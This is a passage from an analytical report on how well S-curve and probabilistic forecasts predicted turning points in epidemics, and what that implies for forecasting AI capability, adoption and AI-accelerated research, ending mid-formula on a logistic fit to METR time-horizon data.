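The forecast can depend heavily on which quantity the curve is fitted to. In 2007 Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first implied that quarterly revenue would level off, and the second that it would peak and decline. Modis favored the second forecast, unless Microsoft underwent a major change, and thought the company might be about halfway through its growth. Microsoft's revenue has since grown several-fold.

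### When conditions change

A forecaster with the right curve and parameters can still be wrong if conditions change. Modis says logistic forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred while the data were accumulating. If competitors launched strong products during that period, a forecast allows for more of them, but not for a war or anything else without precedent in the data.

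Conditions are rarely stable during an epidemic. In *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020), Alberti and Faranda fitted logistic curves to infections in Lombardy, the centre of Italy's first outbreak. The fits became steadier with about a month of data, but they still did not reliably predict the following days. Possible reasons include people breaking the restrictions, new testing rules and late reports.

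More data reduce errors in the estimated parameters and can rule out some curve shapes, but a change that has not happened yet can still make the forecast wrong. The uncertainty intervals from a fitted curve leave out this risk, so forecasters need to add it by judgement.

### What outside knowledge can do

All these limits apply to forecasts made from the growth data alone. Someone who knows the ceiling from another source can put it into the formula for t*. If that source is accurate to within a factor of two, the date is uncertain by one doubling time, plus any error from the growth rate. A hard maximum, such as the total population in an epidemic, is less informative because growth may stop far below it.

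Knowing the ceiling also makes the shape of the curve less important. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point when the original exponential would have reached the ceiling. In the example with no early damping, the inflection point comes one doubling time sooner. Armstrong therefore suggests extending the exponential to the known ceiling, then estimating how much earlier or later the real turn will come. Other shapes could move the date further, particularly if damping starts early.

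Knowing the growth rate seems to help less. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated that ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection point. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They count this as an improvement, but the estimates became more scattered, so the typical error of a single trial stayed about the same, close to 0.2. They also started by assuming that every ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so guessing the average every time without using the data would have scored perfectly on their measure, the average estimate.

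Knowing the mechanism can help more. *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (Pérez-Reche, Neri and colleagues, 2012) studied a fungus spreading between dots of nutrient jelly in a dish. The researchers knew how the dots were arranged and that the fungus could spread only between neighbours. In their model, whether the fungus eventually crosses the dish depends on a single number, the chance that it passes from one dot to the next. They estimated plausible values of that number from the early spread, then ran many simulations to find how often the fungus crossed the dish at each value. Averaging the results gave a probability of crossing without forecasting the day-by-day course. The method works because the layout of the dish is known and fixed, which is rarely true of a human population.

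## Did epidemic forecasters do better with probabilities?

Castro and colleagues concluded that forecasters can give the probabilities of an epidemic's outcomes with confidence, even if they cannot predict when it will peak. Testing this requires many forecasts recorded in advance. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 95% of outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals and about half fall inside the 50% intervals. These shares are called the coverage of the intervals.

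In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

### Forecasts of deaths

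Cramer, Ray and colleagues (*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. One model was the hub's own ensemble, which combined the forecasts submitted each week. Another was a naive baseline, which projected that deaths would stay at their latest level, with uncertainty based on past weekly changes.

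The table shows these two, along with three models from individual teams. The last column compares each model's error with the baseline's, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
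| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| IHME-SEIR | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

Only the ensemble came close to the right coverage at both levels. Most models were overconfident. For half of the 28 models, the 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

The baseline never predicted a rise or a fall, yet its coverage was almost as good as the ensemble's. Intervals can be calibrated simply because they are wide, so good coverage does not make a forecast informative. The ensemble's advantage was its 39% lower error.

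The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. That consistency is valuable to a health agency, which cannot know which model will do best next week.

Ensembles did well in Europe too. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023), Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over 52 weeks. The ensemble outperformed 83% of the models it was compared with on cases and 91% on deaths. Its organisers first took the mean of the submissions, but a few anomalous forecasts made the intervals extremely wide, so they switched to the median. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026), Becker, Sherratt and colleagues recombined the forecasts for five of these countries. Most of the benefit came from the first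 four or so models, and choosing models by their recent performance brought no clear advantage.

Ensembles did not always beat individual models. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which followed 13 teams for ten weeks in late 2020, the ensemble had good coverage but no clear advantage.

Errors grew the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts of US deaths had about 76% more error at four weeks than at one. For most models, though, the share of outcomes that fell within the prediction intervals hardly changed, which suggests that the intervals widened at roughly the right pace. Two teams forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, with about three to four times as much error as at one week. The largest part of that increase came from underestimating how high deaths could rise.

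Coverage did fall at longer horizons in influenza forecasts. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports on an ensemble that predicted hospital admissions in the United States. The coverage of its 95% intervals fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86% to 78% in the second.

### When the trend changed

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come later. A modeller who sees cases rising this week has good reason to expect more deaths in a few weeks, but has no equally clear early signal of a rise in cases. In Europe, the ensemble's death forecasts held up over four weeks while its case forecasts got worse. Sherratt and colleagues advise giving less weight to case forecasts beyond two weeks.

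Forecasts of US COVID-19 cases performed poorly. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts from 26 models over 73 weeks. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the national, state or county level. Coverage was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline in their state forecasts.

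The intervals failed most often when cases were growing quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual case counts for fewer than half of the states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the actual counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

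Forecasters often saw that a rise was possible or even likely, but not how fast it would happen. One team's model had coverage of at least 90% at every geographic level, but the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its model was never tested on the Delta and Omicron waves.

Death forecasts had a milder version of the same problem, and were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but they were very wide. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found a similar trade-off. The Australian forecasts tended to overshoot the peaks, but in the examples from early 2022 the actual peaks still fell inside the intervals. Wide intervals can therefore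 still contain the outcome at a turning point, but they are less useful to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

The American hub asked teams to allow for every way conditions might change, but only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. A probability that leaves out such changes is conditional, like the one Castro and colleagues gave for Spain's first lockdown.

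Short-term forecasting was more straightforward in Germany and Poland in early 2021 because restrictions changed little, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. But forecasters still struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant took over.

Human judgement may help when trends change. During the surge and peak of the 2022–23 influenza season, only one American model, whose name ended in "humanjudgment", kept the coverage of its 95% intervals above 80%. This is weak evidence because the model did not qualify for the full-season comparison.

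### Forecasts before, at and after a peak

In earlier epidemics, a few weeks of data could make a large difference to forecasts. Nishiura (2011), in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, reconstructed forecasts of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan. His model had two unknowns, the initial reproduction number and the number of susceptible people.

Six weeks before the peak, the estimated reproduction number was 1.14, almost the same as the 1.13 later estimated from the whole epidemic. But the estimated number of susceptible people was 11.3 billion, in a country of about 120 million. The model predicted 2.7 billion cases, and its narrow 95% interval, 2.6 to 2.8 billion, contained only impossible values. The actual total was about 20 million.

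Three weeks before the peak, the average error was about 350 times smaller, though the forecasts of weekly cases were too low. From the peak onwards, all later observations fell inside the 95% intervals.

Outside information could have corrected much of the early error. When Nishiura capped the number of susceptible people at Japan's population, the error six weeks before the peak fell more than 200-fold. Fixing the number at 83 million reduced the error further. He took that figure from the completed epidemic, but blood surveys can provide a similar estimate in advance.

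The 2003 outbreak of SARS in Toronto had two waves. Hsieh and Cheng (2006), in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, fitted a separate S-curve to each, using a version of the logistic curve that need not be symmetrical. By their estimates, the first wave reached its inflection point on 25 March, cases began to accelerate again on 27 April, and the second wave reached its inflection point on 24 May. They report that an analyst could have detected these three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. These delays fall within the range of 4 to 27 days that a sudden change took to show in the earlier calculation for daily counts.

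With data up to 25 March, the fit predicted 60 cases in total, with a 95% interval of 55 to 65. Ten days later it predicted 141, with an interval of 116 to 165. By late April the interval had narrowed to 142 to 146, which contained the first wave's final total of 144. Then one undetected patient set off a second wave, which the interval did not allow for, and the outbreak reached 249 cases.

Detecting the second turning point within five days would also have been harder than it looks in hindsight. The warning sign was a rise in the estimated total from 144.1 to 144.8 between 28 April and 2 May. The estimated date of the turning point did not settle until 18 May, three weeks after the event. Hsieh and Cheng also used the dates on which patients' symptoms began, which health officials learn only after a delay.

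### Limits when the rates are known

Better estimates of the rates would not remove all the uncertainty. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied how widely final outbreak sizes vary through chance alone. In his model, each infected person infects others at rate β and stops being infectious at rate γ. Control measures keep γ above β, so the outbreak always dies out, but chance determines how many people each patient infects first. If R = β/γ and the outbreak starts with one person, then

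average size = 1 / (1 − R)

coefficient of variation = √[R(1 + R) / (1 − R)]

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, divided by the average. It is below 1 only if γ is more than about 2.41 times β. With R = 0.8, the average outbreak has five cases, but the standard deviation is about 13. The first patient infects nobody in 56% of these outbreaks, while a few outbreaks grow to dozens of cases.

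Someone who knows R cannot predict the size of the next outbreak, but can calculate the probability of each possible size. This randomness matters most when there are few cases. With 100 independent first patients instead of one, the coefficient of variation of the outbreak's size is a tenth as large. In a national epidemic, uncertainty about the rates therefore usually matters more than this randomness.

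Drake also modelled outbreaks that grow until health officials bring them under control. Longer delays in control increased both the average outbreak size and its coefficient of variation, which was above 1 in every case he tried. Acting early therefore makes outbreaks smaller and their size easier to forecast.

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for a limit without assuming any particular epidemic model. They used more than 25 years of weekly US records for nine diseases, including measles, influenza and polio. Their method divides a record into short runs of d weeks and notes the order of the values in each run. Three weeks, for example, can come in six orders, such as steadily rising or highest in the middle. If pᵢ is the share of runs with order i, then

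H = −Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ) / ln(d!)

The measure of predictability is 1 − H, where H is the permutation entropy. The measure is 0 if all orders are equally common, as in random noise, and 1 if only one order ever occurs.

For all nine diseases, predictability fell as the records got longer. In systems with fixed rules, such as a sine wave, predictability stays constant or improves with more data, so Scarpino and Petri suspect that the way diseases spread changes over time. The measles vaccine, for instance, made measles records less predictable. But they found that most outbreaks end well before this decline matters, and concluded that forecasts of a single outbreak are likely to succeed.

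That conclusion is less encouraging for anyone trying to predict when an epidemic will peak. If an epidemic grows every week, its weekly values are always in ascending order, so it gets a perfect score of 1 even if nobody knows when it will turn. The score measures how regular the ups and downs are and gives little information about how long a rise will last.

### Forecasts that found the peak early

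Some studies did date peaks accurately in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking and forecasting milepost moments of the epidemic in the early-outbreak*, forecast the first COVID-19 wave in mainland China outside Hubei, the province where the pandemic began. Using data up to 29 January 2020, they predicted that daily new cases would first fall on 31 January (one day too late), that active cases would peak on 14 February (three days too late), and that new cases would nearly disappear by 7 March (two days too late).

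The method assumes that new cases relative to active cases shrink by a constant percentage each day, while recoveries and deaths grow by a constant percentage. Both trends must already be visible, so the method applies only once control measures are working. Like the logistic curve, it assumes that growth will stop.

In China that assumption proved correct, because the controls were strict and stayed in place. The study is good evidence that a forecaster can date a peak about two weeks ahead under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about forecasting in real time, since the researchers could choose the starting day and define the milestones after seeing later data. For example, daily cases jumped by 23% on 3 February, and many other accounts date the downturn from then. Measured against that date, the first forecast was three days early instead of one day late.

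The later milestones were also less certain than the close matches suggest. The forecast from 29 January predicted that the last patients would leave hospital on 11 May. With two more days of data, the predicted date became 23 March, seven weeks earlier. Wang and colleagues gave no probabilities that might have warned readers of such a change.

*Real-Time Forecasting of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Chinese Provinces* applied a different method to the same period. The paper acknowledges that cases only declined during its test, so the test could not show whether the method would find a peak.

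Simulated epidemics allow a cleaner test. In *A Simulation Optimization Approach to Epidemic Forecasting*, Nsoesie, Beckman and colleagues (2013) simulated influenza in three American regions and forecast each epidemic from its first four weeks. They predicted the peak four weeks ahead in a Virginia county, six weeks ahead in Miami and seven weeks ahead in Seattle.

However, these forecasts relied on far more information than any real forecaster would have. They used the same detailed network of contacts between people and the same disease model that had generated the epidemics. The network never changed, nobody intervened, and each epidemic had a single peak. Adding random errors of 25% to the daily counts for the Virginia county made the four-week forecasts miss the peak by at least a week.

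Their 95% intervals also describe the average of repeated forecasts. They narrow as researchers run more repetitions, so they do not give the range of dates in which a particular epidemic is likely to peak. The study shows that early data can locate a peak when the forecaster already knows how people meet and how the disease spreads. That is an extreme case of the outside knowledge that helped in Japan.

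### How far to trust the probabilities

The hub's combined forecasts of deaths were close to calibrated on average, with case counts giving advance warning of changes in deaths. Case forecasts lacked such a warning, and their intervals failed when growth sped up or slowed down. An overall average can hide such failures. If 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten but only half in the tenth, overall coverage is still about 90%, the same as for the combined forecasts of US deaths.

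Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring only the weeks around turning points could reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes that never come. A fairer test would start from the forecasts and measure, for example, how often a turn followed when a model gave it a 30% chance.

Such a test needs many turning points, and there were few. Forecasts for the fifty states tend to be wrong at the same time, because a new variant can reach most states within weeks. The number of independent tests is therefore much smaller than the number of forecasts.

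The hubs also asked for forecasts of weekly numbers, whereas Manrubia had suggested forecasting the probability that a peak will come before a given date. Good coverage of next month's deaths does not show that anyone can forecast that probability. The closest evidence comes from Lopez and colleagues, who looked at forecasts that gave at least a 75% chance of a rise in cases. Those forecasts were most common for the weeks in which cases were peaking.

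## Which parts of the epidemic case apply to AI?

Epidemic forecasters struggled most to predict when growth would change. In debates about AI, people usually cite the pandemic as an example of a different mistake, refusing to believe that growth will continue.

### COVID-19 as an argument about AI

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared AI progress to the COVID-19 pandemic in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He recalled that in early 2020 politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility, long after the exponential trend had made its scale obvious. He thought people were repeating the mistake when they noticed that AI still made errors and concluded that it would never work at a human level. He wrote that a sudden stop would be "extremely surprising" after so many years of steady improvement.

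Matt Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) brought the comparison to a much wider audience. Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, reminded readers that in February 2020 anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and that about three weeks later the world had changed. He thinks AI is in the same "this seems overblown" phase. His main evidence is that in his own work he describes an app to an AI system, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished software. This is weak evidence of how long AI will keep improving, though it is good evidence of what AI could do by then.

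*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* bases its argument on the arithmetic of exponential growth. When COVID-19 had infected only 300 people outside China, the press quoted experts who thought it too soon for alarm, while people who followed the growth rate were already worried. The essay says the longest tasks AI can do have doubled in length twice a year, a rate that multiplies anything about a millionfold in a decade.

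Anyone could use the same arithmetic to calculate how soon the trend had to break. At Europe's early doubling time of three days, 300 cases would become eight billion, roughly everyone on Earth, in 74 days. People who extended the trend were still right about the following weeks.

John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, makes this objection to Shumer in *AI Is Not Covid*, pointing out that COVID-19 infections followed a logistic curve. With something like a billion reported infections, another tenfold rise is impossible. But a growing quantity can turn far below its ceiling, as the early waves of infection did. In Spain, growth stopped in April 2020 with most of the population still susceptible, probably in large part because people were staying at home.

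COVID-19 is also a selected example, because people remember it for its continued growth. The SARS outbreak in Toronto ended after 249 cases. Sceptics about AI can select examples too, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which people wrongly expected growth to level off. Official forecasters, for instance, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but it did not. According to the essay, every exponential eventually flattens, but there is no reason to expect this to happen just when someone is analysing the chart.

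The epidemic comparison supports Schrittwieser and Shumer's inference that AI's present failures are no reason to expect progress to stop. It also supports Coogan's inference that exponential growth will end at some point, but neither side can use it to predict when.

### Mechanism, population and units

Epidemiologists know why infections multiply and why that growth must eventually stop. They can count the population and measure how long people stay infectious. AI forecasters know much less about their subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, they understand how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. Nobody fully understands why models improve so regularly with more computing power and data, or whether that will last.

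For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. In its simplest form,

chance of no change in the next s years = t / (t + s)

where t is the number of years since the last change. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives t = 7, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

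This result depends heavily on what counts as the last change. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year recently, compared with about threefold before 2024. Counting from 2024 instead of 2019 gives t = 2 and raises the chance of a change within two years to 50%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be another acceleration.

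A ceiling helps forecast the turning point only if it is reasonably close. Coogan estimates that the energy used for AI could grow by a factor of 10^15 before humanity was capturing all the sun's output. That is about 50 doublings, so even if energy use doubled every year, the limit would be about 50 years away, and many other things could stop growth first.

Capability also lacks a natural unit. Health officials can count infections, however imperfectly, and chips have a measurable speed. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it must level off even if AI systems keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining results from many tests into one open-ended score. Like IQ, it ranks systems well, but equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in ability.

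Changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, can move an inflection point or remove it. A sudden break in the trend is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If progress abruptly doubles in speed, the break appears at the same time on any smooth scale, and the ratio of the speeds immediately before and after it stays the same. But analysts have to average the speed over many months on each side of the break, and over periods that long the ratio depends on the scale.

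### Adoption as infection

AI adoption resembles an epidemic more closely than AI capability does. Someone who sees a colleague save time with an AI tool may try it too, and such encounters become more common as the number of users grows. Once most of the likely users have adopted the tool, a smaller share of these encounters leads to a new user. The Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread, combines this imitation with independent adoption.

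The comparison is still loose, because a company can give AI to thousands of employees in a day without any contact between them. People can also stop using a product and return when it improves. Shumer tells readers who were unimpressed by ChatGPT in 2023 that they were right at the time but should try again. Better models can thus enlarge the group of potential users, whereas the susceptible group in a simple SIR model only shrinks.

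People also differ in how useful they find AI. Anyone could fall ill during the pandemic, as Coogan notes, but a surgeon or a teacher has less immediate reason than a programmer to care about coding agents. As in the simulated epidemics with two groups, if programmers adopt first, their adoption curve is little help in predicting whether or when surgeons will follow.

### Decisions that change the trend

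Governments changed the course of the epidemic by closing schools and businesses. Investors, governments and AI companies can similarly change the course of AI by withholding money, restricting chips or agreeing to slow down. Even in physical technologies, progress sometimes stops for such reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten, airspeed records stopped at about 3,500 km/h partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type of engine.

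AI executives have discussed a deliberate slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If companies slowed down, a forecast based on the trend up to September would be too high, even if it was right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

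Forecasts may affect the growth of epidemics and AI differently. A forecast of soaring infections encourages people to stay at home, which makes the surge less likely. A forecast of soaring AI capability can instead attract investment that helps it come true, though it can also prompt calls for restrictions.

A useful AI forecast therefore needs to include its conditions, as Castro and colleagues did when they calculated what would happen under Spain's first lockdown. The forecast "Time horizons will double within seven months" omits the forecaster's assumptions about spending, chip supply and regulation. If it fails, nobody can tell whether the trend changed by itself or because someone intervened.

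### One S-curve after another

COVID-19 had several waves, in part because new variants replaced old ones. Technologies can also advance in waves. Astral Codex Ten describes the history of airspeed records as three or four generations of engines, from propellers to jets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, and then a better type replaced it.

The table shows how this can mislead a forecaster. The first method is the logistic curve from the start of the report, with a ceiling of 1,000. The second method starts at 1 at step 4, also initially doubles with every step, and has a ceiling of one million. The record at each step is the higher of the two values.

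| Step | First method | Second method | Record | Growth of record over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 204 | 16 | 204 | 3.4-fold |
| 10 | 506 | 64 | 506 | 2.5-fold |
| 12 | 804 | 256 | 804 | 1.6-fold |
| 14 | 943 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1.3-fold |
| 16 | 985 | 4,079 | 4,079 | 4.0-fold |
| 18 | 996 | 16,120 | 16,120 | 4.0-fold |

An analyst who fits a logistic curve to the record at step 12 finds a ceiling of about 1,000. This is correct for the first method, but the record passes that level by step 14 and is soon growing as fast as ever. Nothing in the record shows this beforehand. An analyst who also tracked the second method would have seen it doubling steadily for several steps while it was still too weak to set a record.

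AI may already have had one such change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. For those three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures well, so the data do not establish exactly what happened. Researchers have also fitted METR's data with one S-curve for the underlying models and another for reasoning.

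Knowing about a new method can sometimes help predict when its effect will fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Spending on one item can't grow much faster than the whole budget for long once it makes up a large share. This forecast is more informative than the general observation that exponentials end, because it gives a mechanism and a date. It could still be wrong if researchers find another method in the meantime.

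### When AI speeds up AI research

An epidemic eventually slows its own growth because infections use up susceptible people. AI systems can help researchers build better AI systems, so progress in AI might instead speed itself up. In the general growth equation dx/dt = r·x·H(x), the damping term H could then rise above 1 before it falls, and the next change in the trend would be an acceleration.

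METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

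They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Bot Mutiny reports that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the researchers.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. The baseline could also have been an unusually slow period, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Lorica (2026) warns in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results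 may not carry over to more complex work, because many of the tests have clear answers.

It is also somewhat uncertain whether the trend became steeper or simply jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, could explain the scores of its public models, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A combination is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched them quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whereas a steeper slope brings each one forward by more than the last.

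METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The AI systems were not yet making major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by themselves.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research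 right now* (Cotra, 2026). Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The 80% figure is therefore best treated as the judgement of well-informed people. There is more public evidence for the speed-up itself, because METR published the index scores behind it.

Well-informed people had not expected this turn. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some observers moved their forecasts for advanced AI to earlier dates after reading the assessment.

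### Can the faster pace last?

Ajeya Cotra explains why even a steady doubled pace would require more and more help from AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's model, a system's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If the two originally contributed equally, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

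Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

research output ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same computing power, two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, each further improvement also takes more work. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, researchers would need about ten times the effective labour that humans alone would provide. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are unreliable and her estimate depends on simplified assumptions.

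In this model, progress holds its doubled pace or accelerates further if AI's contribution to research grows quickly enough, and slows down again if that contribution stops growing. Whether the contribution grows quickly enough depends on how much each improvement in AI helps research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

AI research may therefore have a threshold like the one in the Spanish epidemic. Near that threshold, a year of data could fit both further acceleration and a slowdown. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how close the threshold is.

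### What the analogy predicts

If capability behaves like the early epidemic, extending the recent trend should work for a short time and then fail without much warning. Logistic fits to the first COVID-19 waves gave good forecasts for about four days, slightly more than one doubling time. If the forecast horizon scales with the doubling time, it would be about five months for a capability trend that doubles every four months, and nine months for one that doubles every seven. S-curves fitted to the data should put the ceiling too low, and new models should soon exceed it. Any upward break in the trend should follow new methods or more effective use of AI in research. If curve fitting repeatedly predicted breaks correctly years ahead, that would be strong evidence against the analogy.

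Computing power should be easier to forecast. Chips do not spread by contact, and companies have to order them, build data centres and find electricity before they can use them. A forecaster who knows the factories' capacity is like the researchers who knew the layout of the fungus's dish. Supply limits should therefore give earlier warning of a slowdown than the growth curve, as long as buyers want all the chips factories can make.

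Adoption should follow an S-curve most closely, growing fastest when AI has reached about half its eventual users. That eventual number should be hard to estimate from early data, and estimates should settle only after growth has begun to slow. But better or cheaper AI could set off a second wave among people who ignored the first, so a plateau might be temporary.

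## Can a bend be found in AI capability data?

METR's time horizon data provide a fairly good test of whether AI capability behaves like an early epidemic, because the data are public and several analysts have fitted different curves to them.

### A bend upwards

The clearest change in the data so far is an acceleration. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that only six models supported the faster rate.

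The case was stronger five months later, when Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. Greenblatt had thought that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month by OpenAI, reached a little over two hours, so growth had sped up less than he had thought it might.

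In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its set and removed some flawed ones. The average doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR found that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well, which is what a break in the trend would produce. On the new tasks, recent models had improved about tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months. Both figures are correct, because the 196-day figure averages over the break and the 3.6-month figure describes growth since then.

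If the break came at the start of 2024, METR needed about 14 months and six models before it could suggest one. This roughly matches the earlier calculation, in which a halved growth rate took six releases to detect when a typical measurement was off by half a doubling. Another ten months passed before the evidence was fairly solid.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. As a rough check, going from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours by November 2026 takes 4.1 doublings in 15 months, or one every 3.7 months.

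*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of this by November 2026. But 3.6 months is an average, so it could hide a very recent change in either direction.

For the update, METR also tested the models on work that requires judgment, and they did much worse. In one task, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. The straight line on METR's chart therefore describes tasks with clear answers. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for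 judgment, so nobody can tell whether that ability is growing exponentially or has passed a turning point.

### An S-curve through the same points

In February 2026, between METR's two updates, three researchers argued that growth might already be levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons:

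h = γ / [1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂))]

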